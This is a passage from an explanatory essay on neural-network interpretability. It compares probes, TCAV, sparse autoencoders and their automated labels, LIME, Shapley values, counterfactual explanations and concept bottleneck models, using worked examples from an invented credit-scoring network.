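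McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes on a program that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it can't have picked up its concepts from human games. For up to 100,000 positions per concept, they calculated features such as whether the player was in check or still had both bishops. They took other concepts, such as threats, from the formulas inside Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Many of the probes did badly until AlphaZero had trained for about 32,000 steps, then improved quickly. Accuracy rose with depth until about halfway through the network, then levelled off. The same probes did poorly on the raw board and on the network before training, so AlphaZero must have computed something related to these concepts.

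In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for interpretability tools, probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained language model and 84% on a model with random weights. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can often still recover which words were there. Reporting only the 94% would credit the trained model with a lot that was already in the text.

### Concept activation vectors

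A probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not whether the concept makes any difference to the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tried to measure this with a method called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It has four steps:

1. Someone collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random examples.
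2. They pass both sets through the network and find the flat boundary that best separates the two kinds of activity in one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the concept, with a length of 1.
3. For each input, they work out how fast the output would change if the layer's activity a moved a tiny distance ε in that direction: S = [output(a + ε·v) − output(a)] / ε, as ε shrinks to zero. This is called the directional derivative.
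4. The TCAV score for a class, such as zebras, is the fraction of that class's inputs for which S is positive.

Suppose loan officers pick out files of applicants they would call "overstretched", and the boundary in the credit network gives v = (−0.6, 0.8), so overstretched applicants tend to have a low h1 and a high h2. The score is h1 − 0.5·h2, so S = 1·(−0.6) − 0.5·(0.8) = −1. We can check this with our applicant, whose hidden units are both at 0.4. Moving them 0.1 in the direction of v changes them to 0.34 and 0.48, and her score falls from 0.2 to 0.1. S is −1 for every applicant here because the last step is a weighted sum, and since it is never positive, the TCAV score for granting loans is 0. In a deeper network, S varies from input to input. If it were positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score would be 0.8.

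Any set of examples, even a meaningless one, produces a direction. Kim and her co-authors therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random examples, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The concept "female" mattered for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender.

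They also tried TCAV on a network that grades an eye disease, diabetic retinopathy, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for scored high. For grade 1, a sign that doctors associate with grade 2 also scored fairly high, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. I think this is the best argument for looking for human concepts in networks, because a person could say what was wrong with the network without knowing its arithmetic.

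TCAV measures sensitivity, but people who ask for reasons usually want to know what contributed to the result. *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that a large S doesn't show how much the concept contributed to a decision. The newcomer who got her loan has an S of −1 like everyone else, so more overstretch would have lowered her score, but her h2 is zero, so it took nothing off. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that the vectors can be inconsistent between layers and can mix one concept with another. If overstretched applicants also tend to be young, the vector for "overstretched" may partly represent youth.

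### Splitting the activity into features

Both methods start with a concept that somebody already has in mind, so neither can find anything in M−H. Going through the units one at a time doesn't work well either, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around both problems. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy one layer of the first, using a much longer list of numbers called features, of which only a few may be active at once. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form, where x is the layer's activity, f is the list of features, x̂ is the copy, and the Ws and bs are numbers set by training:

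- f = max(0, W_E·x + b_E)
- x̂ = W_D·f + b_D
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of f)

The first part of the loss increases as the copy gets worse, and the second increases with the number of features used. The number λ sets the weight of the second part.

An invented layer with two units shows what the second part does. Suppose the layer's activity is (1, 0) for texts about mortgages, (0, 1) for texts about tennis, and (0.6, 0.8) for recipes. The first unit is then active for both mortgages and recipes, two unrelated topics. An autoencoder could copy the activity for a recipe as 0.6 of the mortgage feature plus 0.8 of the tennis feature, with a penalty of 1.4λ. If it has a recipe feature, it could instead use 1.0 of that, with a penalty of 1.0λ. Both copies are perfect, so training favours the recipe feature because its penalty is smaller.

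The features come without names. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used an autoencoder with 131,000 features for a single part of Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers have another language model label them.

### Scoring a label

A label gets a good score if it predicts when its feature will be active. In *C²R* (2026), for example, one language model wrote a label for each feature from 15 samples of text. A second model used the label to guess whether the feature would be active on 15 new samples, and the score was the share of correct guesses. The second model's guesses matched those of human annotators 97.3% of the time.

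We can test the unit h2 in the same way. The table compares the labels "debtor" and "long-settled debtor", and assumes that the judge treats 0.5 as the minimum value that counts for both debt and residence.

| Debt | Years at address | h2 | Guess from "debtor" | Guess from "long-settled debtor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | On (wrong) | Off |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Off | Off |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | On (wrong) | Off |
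| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | On | On |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | On | On |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | On | On |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | On | Off (wrong) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | On (wrong) | On (wrong) |

On the first six rows, "long-settled debtor" scores 1.0 and "debtor" scores 0.67. Adding the last two rows lowers the score for "long-settled debtor" to 0.75, because the label doesn't account for heavy debt making up for a shorter stay. So the score depends a lot on whether the test includes hard cases. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats every label as a hypothesis and describes newer methods that search for counterexamples. It also mentions a test for whether one label fits several unrelated features equally well.

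Other scoring methods are stricter about detail. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the scorer in "detection" only has to identify which passages activate a feature. In "fuzzing" it has to identify which words within them do, and in "simulation" it has to predict the strength of the feature at every word. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared all three with scores given by people. Fuzzing had the highest correlation, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. These correlations are moderate, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, so a label's score doesn't mean much on its own.

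A good label score means even less because random networks get good scores too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from language models with random weights can score surprisingly close to those from trained ones. This makes sense if many features respond to a particular word. A feature that is active on the word "bank" is easy to label, and the label will predict its activity very well, but a network can have such a feature without learning anything. *SAEBench* found that the trained model scored slightly higher than the random one on labels, and much higher on most tests that used known concepts.

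### Does the network use what the label names?

Predicting when a feature is active shows only a correlation, and McGrath and his co-authors warn that their probes have the same limitation. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the output.

Suppose the credit network had a third hidden unit that stored the applicant's age, and that the last step multiplied it by zero. A probe would recover age perfectly, but changing the unit's value would not change any score. An applicant who heard that the probe had recovered age might reasonably suspect discrimination.

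Changing a feature can also mislead people about why the network made a decision. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* distinguishes between features that predict something, features that people can use to steer the output, and features through which the network reached its decision. Raising the newcomer's h2 from 0 to 0.4 would lower her score from 0.5 to 0.3, and she would lose the loan. So h2 can steer the decision, but it had no part in the one she received. For the long-term resident, setting h2 to zero would turn his refusal into a loan, so h2 did make the difference in his case.

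Some human concepts pass causal tests. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, found that strengthening the direction for a known chess concept made the program's moves fit that concept better. For image networks, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of artificial images that differed in exactly one attribute to check whether the features already matched to that attribute changed with it. Autoencoders with longer lists of features could do worse on this test, so a finer division of the activity isn't necessarily closer to human concepts.

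The most worrying result I know of is from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built autoencoders for trained language models, but fixed either the directions of the features or the pattern of when the features were active at random values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and predicting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). So a feature may not be one of the network's own concepts, even if changing it has the effect we would expect from its label.

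A feature's label usually describes what activates it, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automated system that covers both. Two researchers judged its descriptions of 40 features and agreed on whether a description was plausible in 92.5% of cases. They agreed only 70% of the time on whether the input and output sides matched, shifted or diverged. The sample is small, and a plausible description may not be faithful to what the network computes. Still, a description of h2 would need to cover both sides, because an applicant couldn't learn from "debt together with long residence" that the combination counts against her.

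### Features that change from run to run

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same network, changing only the random starting values, and in their Llama 3 example only 30% of the features were shared. If the autoencoders had found the network's real concepts, they should have found the same ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the network's activity rather than a list of what the model truly uses. *PhysSAE* (2026) found something similar in networks that solve physics equations, where the average similarity between matched features was about 0.35, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

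But the 30% figure probably overstates the problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the model's output. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. Groups of unstable features also tended to cover the same small region of the activity in every run, though each run divided that region differently.

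Suppose one autoencoder divides a region of the network's activity into "late payments" and "high balances", and another divides the same region into "recent trouble" and "old trouble". Both could reproduce the activity equally well. A bank could then give an applicant either of two sets of reasons for the same refusal, depending on which autoencoder it used, and neither would be wrong as a description of the activity.

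### How alike are human and machine concepts?

Chess is a good place to compare a network's concepts with people's because players have named so many. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network with 270 million adjustable numbers that plays at grandmaster level. They tested four of its 18 layers and could identify the concepts with up to about 85% accuracy in the early ones. Accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65% by layer 15, and they describe the later layers as "alien".

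I am not sure the evidence supports this. A network that is about to choose a move may no longer need a separate record of who controls the centre, just as the credit network's final score no longer contains the applicant's income. In AlphaZero, accuracy mostly levelled off in the later layers. McGrath and his co-authors suggest that those layers either select the move or compute things outside the researchers' list of concepts.

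Lomasov and his co-authors also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, to see whether the network had only memorised familiar patterns. The probes kept most of their accuracy. They report a drop of 10 to 20% in their abstract, but the falls in their detailed results range from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

Schut and her co-authors looked for M−H more directly. They passed 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and counted the independent directions in the activity each set produced. In one late layer, they found 7,857 directions for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, although the human positions were slightly more varied as raw input. This suggests that AlphaZero's games involve something that human games lack. The evidence is weak on its own, because the difference is only about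 5% and a direction isn't necessarily a concept. The study's stronger evidence is that grandmasters improved after seeing examples of the new concepts.

Networks can also use patterns that people can't see. Tiny changes to a photograph, often invisible to people, can make a network classify it as something else. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes exploit real patterns. They altered images so that a network put them in the wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked like mistakes to a person, but the new network classified many ordinary photographs correctly, so the altered images must have contained something that helps to tell the classes apart. Kim and her co-authors had already made an image of essentially random noise that a network classified as a zebra with 100% confidence. Its TCAV scores differed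 from those of real zebras, which at least shows that the network wasn't using "striped" in the usual way.

### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

The most ambitious claim on the other side is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if they differ in design or if some learn from images and others from text. If people's concepts reflect the same world, one might hope that the models are converging on those concepts too.

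Researchers can test whether two models have converged by giving them the same items and comparing which items each represents as similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. To correct for this, they shuffled the items to measure how much similarity arises by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Models still matched on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those items were.

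Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the overall trend because of how it treats the best match among many layers. They regard overall convergence as an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more philosophical problem that similar activity could come from chance correlations and needn't mean that two models represent the same thing.

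Even if the hypothesis is true, networks could converge on concepts that people have no words for. Two banks that trained networks on similar files might both end up with a unit like h2, and applicants would be no better off. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to people, deriving the prediction that if brains share the same picture of the world, larger models should match recordings of brain activity better. Evidence of that kind would suggest more overlap between people's concepts and networks' concepts, but it wouldn't show whether the shared concepts have names. Lomasov and his co-authors cite Shani and colleagues, who found that people and language models compress information in different ways.

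### Will larger models close the gap?

Hewitt and his co-authors consider the view that the gap between human and machine concepts will close on its own. A few years ago, language models could barely write a paragraph, and now they write useful poems, code and emails. On this view, the set of concepts that people and models share has grown with scale and will keep growing until it includes all of them.

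Hewitt and his co-authors conclude that people will need new words, for two reasons. First, models will probably continue to react to things people can't reason about, such as a meaningless change to one word of a prompt that completely changes the answer. Second, the gap between machine and human concepts may well have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but it should widen once machines overtake them, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what only a machine can do.

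Some of the AlphaZero results fit the second reply. As AlphaZero got stronger, its activity predicted Stockfish's measure of threats better at first, then worse. Something similar happened in its later layers with Stockfish's measure of material, the value of the pieces on the board. But Stockfish's formulas only approximate what chess players mean by "threats" and "material". AlphaZero might have moved away from the formula for threats because it had learned something closer to what players mean by the word.

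I also don't think superhuman performance has to involve new concepts. Schut and her co-authors say it could come from more computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or knowledge that people don't have. They observe that the concepts they found in AlphaZero often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. People might be able to describe many of these concepts in existing words, though at length.

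The two sides may also be measuring different things. A model might share 100 concepts with people and have 50 of its own, while its successor shares 1,000 and has 2,000 of its own. People would find the successor much easier to talk to, even though a larger proportion of its concepts would have no name. They would see the number of shared concepts grow, but couldn't infer from that how many unshared concepts the model has.

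### How much do the labels cover?

Nobody knows what fraction of a real network's concepts have accurate labels, because nobody has a full list of the concepts. Korznikov and his co-authors made artificial data from features they chose, so that they had the full list. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real networks may be easier or harder, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activity well while missing most of the true features. In the invented layer with two units, an autoencoder without a recipe feature could reproduce the activity for every recipe perfectly by mixing its mortgage and tennis features. The labels for those features would then describe recipes in terms of unrelated subjects.

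Current labels describe fairly well what sort of input activates a feature, at least for the more stable features, but they are much less reliable for explaining how the network reached a decision. A single figure for how much of the calculation the labels cover would also hide what matters most to the person asking. Suppose the bank has a good label for h1, "what the applicant can afford", and none for h2. For the long-term resident, h1 adds 0.5 to the score and h2 subtracts 0.2, so the label covers the larger part of the calculation but leaves out h2, without which he would have got the loan.

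## What do the standard explanation methods say, and what do they leave out?

The most common explanation methods avoid labelling hidden units by describing a decision in terms people already use. Feature attribution uses the names of the inputs. A counterfactual explanation describes a difference that would have changed the result, and a concept bottleneck model uses a list of concepts chosen in advance. Each method translates the computation into a limited vocabulary and may leave out whatever that vocabulary can't express.

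Our applicant (income 0.5, debt 0.6, years at address 0.8) is a good test case. She scored 0.2 but needed 0.5. The unit for debt combined with long residence, h2, lowered her score by 0.2.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. One popular method is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It replaces the network with a simpler formula that behaves similarly for files like the applicant's:

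1. Make many altered copies of her file.
2. Run each copy z through the network f to get its score, f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the copy is to her real file.
4. Find the weighted sum of the inputs, g, that minimises Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]², plus a penalty if g uses many inputs.

Both hidden units are on for our applicant, and they stay on if her inputs change only slightly. The network then reduces to a single weighted sum:

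score = (2·income − debt) − 0.5·(debt + years − 1) = 2·income − 1.5·debt − 0.5·years + 0.5

If the copies are all close to her file, LIME will recover this formula (leaving the penalty aside), which correctly gives her 0.2. But suppose she uses the formula to work out what would have happened if she had moved recently and had only 0.2 for years at her address. The formula gives 0.5, enough for a loan, whereas the network gives 0.4, because h2 can't go below zero.

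In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter compare approximations of this kind to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. Such an approximation can be very useful to an expert who knows where it fails, but a layperson who takes it as a description of how the network works may be misled, as our applicant would be.

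Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way of dividing winnings among players who cooperate. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's SHAP (2017) made them popular for explaining models. To use them, the bank has to compare our applicant with somebody. It starts with the other person's file, replaces the inputs with our applicant's one at a time, and notes how much the score changes at each step. The order can matter, so it averages over all possible orders. As a formula, the Shapley value of input i is:

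φ(i) = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!]·[v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have our applicant's values and the rest have the other person's. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose the bank compares her with either of two approved applicants, a high earner (income 0.7, debt 0.4, years 0.5) or someone with low debt (income 0.5, debt 0.2, years 0.5).

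| Inputs replaced with our applicant's | Score, starting from the high earner | Score, starting from the low-debt applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Debt | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Years | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Income and debt | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Income and years | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Debt and years | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.20 |

We start with the high earner's values and replace them one at a time with our applicant's. Replacing income lowers the score by 0.40 in every order. Replacing debt lowers it by 0.25 if years at the address hasn't been replaced yet, and by 0.30 if it has. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so debt's average effect is −0.275. Replacing years at the address lowers the score by 0.10 before debt is replaced and by 0.15 afterwards, for an average of −0.125.

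If we start from the low-debt applicant, income makes no difference because both applicants have an income of 0.5. Debt lowers the model's output by 0.45 or 0.60, depending on the order in which we change the features, and years lowers it by 0.15 or 0.

| Compared with | Income | Debt | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earner | −0.40 | −0.275 | −0.125 | −0.80 |
| Low-debt applicant | 0 | −0.525 | −0.075 | −0.60 |

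The main "reason" changes from income to debt, although the network and our applicant are the same. Neither answer is wrong, because "why did the high earner do better than me?" and "why did the low-debt applicant do better than me?" are different questions. But a bank could send her the figures without saying which applicant she was compared with. Programs often average over many past applicants instead. Averaging over these two gives −0.20 for income, −0.40 for debt and −0.10 for years, which answers a question few people would think to ask.

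No comparison is neutral. Mittelstadt and his co-authors point out that if a model accepts only files with a salary, a program can't measure the salary's importance by removing it. Somebody has to pick another salary to compare it with, and it isn't clear which. Photographs raise the same problem. If the program compares each part of a picture with plain grey, grey areas will seem not to matter, and if it compares the picture with a blurred copy, colour will seem not to matter. Mittelstadt and his co-authors also warn that whoever gives an explanation may have ulterior motives. For example, a bank that would rather talk about debt than income could choose a comparison that makes debt seem more important.

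Shapley values divide the effect of h2 between debt and years, but nothing seems to be missing because the values always add up to the whole difference in score. In the comparison with the high earner, h2 accounts for 0.20 of the difference. The method assigns 0.125 of this to years and includes the other 0.075 in the figure for debt. Long residence makes no difference for applicants without debts, but someone reading −0.125 next to "years at address" would probably conclude that the bank dislikes it in general. Some versions of the method also give a figure for each pair of inputs, which would show that debt and years interact, but the bank would still have to explain what the combination means.

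### What would have had to be different

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. In their example, someone denied a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. They argue that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and that none of this requires describing the inside of the system.

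The program looks for the smallest change to the file that produces the desired score. If x is the applicant's file, x′ is the altered file and y′ is the score she needs, it solves:

minimise over x′, while increasing λ: λ·[f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises files that miss the target score, and the second penalises files far from the original. The program keeps raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. We can work out the changes for our applicant by hand.

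| Change | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income to 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Granted |
| Cut debt to 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Granted |
| Cut years at address to 0.4 or less | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | Refused |
| Raise income to 0.55 and cut years to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | Granted |

No change in years at the address is enough by itself. Unlike the LIME formula, these statements are exactly true of the network.

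Which change counts as smallest depends on the distance d. If the bank simply adds up the changes, raising income by 0.15 beats cutting debt by 0.20. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people, using the median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

Suppose the MAD is 0.1 for income and 0.2 for debt. The change in income would have a distance of 1.5 and the change in debt a distance of 1.0, so the bank would tell her about her debt instead. If the bank squared the raw changes before adding them up, the nearest approved file would have about 0.09 more income, 0.07 less debt and a years value about 0.02 lower. That counterfactual is also true, but it is awkward to explain.

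The choice of distance made a large difference when Wachter and her co-authors trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test score and race. With a plain squared distance, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 to get an average prediction. The distance based on the MAD gave short, sensible answers, such as needing a test score of 34. For the two Black students among the five examples, the answer also included being white.

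The counterfactuals for the three white students didn't change race, even though the network's predictions depended on it. The paper warns that a counterfactual can show that a characteristic mattered, but not that it was irrelevant. The same applies to our applicant's years at her address. If the bank tells her only that she needed an income of 0.65, they seem irrelevant. But if her value for years at her address had been 0.4 or less, she would have needed an income of only 0.55.

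She might also take the counterfactual as advice. Suppose she raises her income to 0.65, and by then her value for years at her address is 0.9. Her h1 is now 0.7 and her h2 is 0.5, so she scores 0.45 and the bank refuses her again. The original statement was true, but it assumed that everything else would stay the same. Wachter and her co-authors acknowledge that their method treats the inputs as independent, but they argue that causal models are hard to build and harder to explain, and that simple counterfactuals are still useful, for example for spotting errors in one's file. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals. This would help our applicant a good deal, especially if the bank included the one that mentions her address.

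### Making the network use named concepts

Feature attribution and counterfactuals leave the network as it is, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, change it so that it computes its answer from human concepts. One part, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and another part, f, computes the answer from those predictions alone. In their main example, g estimates ten things that radiologists look for in a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f uses the ten estimates to grade the patient's arthritis.

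Training requires examples with labels for both the concepts and the answer. Koh and his co-authors compared three ways of doing it. In *independent* training, f learns from the true concept labels, and g learns separately to predict those labels. In *sequential* training, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions. In *joint* training, both learn together by minimising:

loss = (error in the answer) + λ·(sum of the errors in the concepts)

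The table compares the results with those of a standard network that ignores the concepts. The x-ray figures are root mean square errors, a kind of average error, on a 0-to-3 grading scale. In the other task, the network had to identify 200 species of bird using 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

| Model | Error on x-rays | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
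| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the concepts are the ones doctors already use to define the grades. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But it can make a network more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers pasted the birds onto misleading backgrounds, the bottleneck models misclassified about 48 to 50% of the pictures, compared with 63% for the standard network.

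The main attraction is that users can correct the concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value and get a new grade. Correcting just two concepts reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, no radiologists took part. The program looked up the correct values in the dataset, and Koh and colleagues say that it would take careful studies with people to show that a doctor and a model do better together. Corrections also made the grades slightly worse in a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight in training, so its "bone spurs" value can't have measured quite what a radiologist means by the term.

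### When a concept carries more than its name

Leakage occurs when a concept's score contains information that doesn't belong to the concept. Suppose our bank builds a bottleneck model with a single concept, "can afford the loan", and loan officers label past applicants yes or no based only on income and debt. The newcomer and the long-term resident from earlier have the same income (0.55) and debt (0.6), and both are a yes. The model gives each applicant a score, and the bank reads anything above 0.25 as a yes.

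The model could give the newcomer an affordability score of 0.5 and the long-term resident 0.3. Both scores count as correct, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But the last step grants a loan only at 0.5, so the long-term resident doesn't get one. Because the affordability score now includes the effect of h2, the bank would tell him that he scored too low on affordability, when the real difference between him and the newcomer is how long he has lived at his address.

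Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage in the x-ray task. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80, but jointly trained models with one concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they achieved with all ten. The true value of one concept doesn't contain enough information to predict the grade that well, so the jointly trained models must have been passing other information through the concept. Independent training mostly prevented this, because g was not trained to improve the grade prediction.

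Margeloiu and colleagues also used feature attribution on the bird models to see which parts of a photograph each concept depended on, and found that "leg colour" didn't depend on the leg. They acknowledge that the attribution methods could be at fault. But Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a network could get the leg colour right by recognising the species, without using the legs.

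*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it and Y is the correct answer, Ĉ leaks information about the task when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). It can also leak information about a different concept on the list. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) scores each concept for both kinds of leakage, which would help a bank identify which of its labels to distrust. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether the model's versions of them predict the answer better than their true values do.

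Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, although most researchers regard it as a defect. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and a model that has to recognise reptiles from a list without "scales" will do badly unless it can get the information some other way. The paper also points out that if the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers. It calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when users correct its concepts.

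These are reasonable conditions for a tool that doctors work with, but they aren't enough for someone who wants to know why a bank refused him. A reviewer could change the long-term resident's affordability score to a clear yes, and he would get the loan. So the model would respond properly to correction even though the bank had given him a false reason. Koh and his co-authors also mention giving the model a separate route for information the concepts miss. The bank could then admit that it couldn't name part of the reason for its decision. But users could no longer be sure of correcting a concept cleanly, because the extra route might carry information about it too.

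### Who chooses the concepts?

Someone has to write the list of concepts and label the examples. Labelling is expensive, and 100 concepts cost roughly 100 times as much to label as one. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 had used the same collection of bird photographs. One popular task is predicting whether a face is attractive. Each of the ten most popular datasets had at least one problem, such as labelling errors, missing values, subjective concepts or no practical reason for anyone to correct a concept.

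Many researchers now use a language model to generate the concepts and labels. This saves money, but Skirzyński and colleagues warn that it can introduce errors that are hard to measure. It also means that the words used to explain one neural network come from another.

A longer list of concepts does not guarantee a better model. Skirzyński and his co-authors built a test in which a model checks Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 are correct. If the model misjudges each concept 1% of the time, independently of the others, it will reject about 24% of valid boards (1 − 0.99²⁷).

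They also point out that some companies' software already works like a bottleneck model. A developer writes a fixed set of questions, a language model answers them, and a rule turns the answers into an action. The loan agent described earlier could work this way, with questions like "Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year?" Its decisions would be much easier to explain, and people could argue about whether those were the right questions. But the bank would choose them. Radiologists had agreed on what to look for in a knee long before anyone built a model, whereas lenders and applicants haven't agreed on what makes someone a good borrower. And nobody would think to include h2, because people don't have the concept.

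### Filling the gaps by guessing

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, use research by Malle and others to work out what people need from an explanation of an AI system. Their example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris was covering its camera, so it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h and drove at 50. It then hit a bump that nobody could have seen, left the road and crashed. The explanation has four components:

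- *Internal representation* is how the system sees the situation. The car took the limit to be 50.
- *Representation causes* are what made it see the situation that way, which here means the sign, the camera and the debris.
- *External causes* affected the outcome without affecting how the system saw things. The bump is one, because the car would have misread the sign with or without it.
- A *contrast case* shows what would have happened otherwise. With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

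Jacovi and his co-authors argue that if one of these is missing, people will guess at it, often by imagining what they themselves would have been thinking. The argument is only that people tend to assume AI systems have a point of view, not that the systems really have one.

Every method they examined leaves out at least one component. Feature attribution points to causes but doesn't show how the system represents them. Suppose a program rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an attribution method highlights "Mexican". The reader can't tell whether the program took the word as a nationality or a type of food, or which other word would have changed the rating. Methods that detect concepts, such as TCAV, have the opposite gap. They may show that a network represented whiskers in a picture of a cat, but not what caused it to. A reader will assume the cause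 was the cat's whiskers, but it could have been blades of grass in the background.

They didn't examine counterfactual explanations or bottleneck models, which also have gaps. A counterfactual gives our applicant a cause and a contrast case, but she has to guess what the network used her income to represent. She will probably guess that it represented what she could afford, which is right about h1 but misses h2. A bottleneck model labels its representations without showing what produced them, so "leg colour" could depend on something other than legs. External causes are also easy to overlook. If the bank had raised its minimum score from 0.2 to 0.5 the week before, that alone would have changed our applicant's result from approval to refusal without changing her Shapley values.

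This is an analysis of how an imagined reader would understand each method. It predicts what people will misunderstand, but doesn't measure how often they do.

The framework's most debatable feature is its definition of success. Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if it gives someone a coherent picture of the system, meaning one that further observations don't contradict. It doesn't have to be correct. They think explanations probably can't be both completely faithful and readable, and they note that people accept each other's explanations all the time without a guarantee that they are true.

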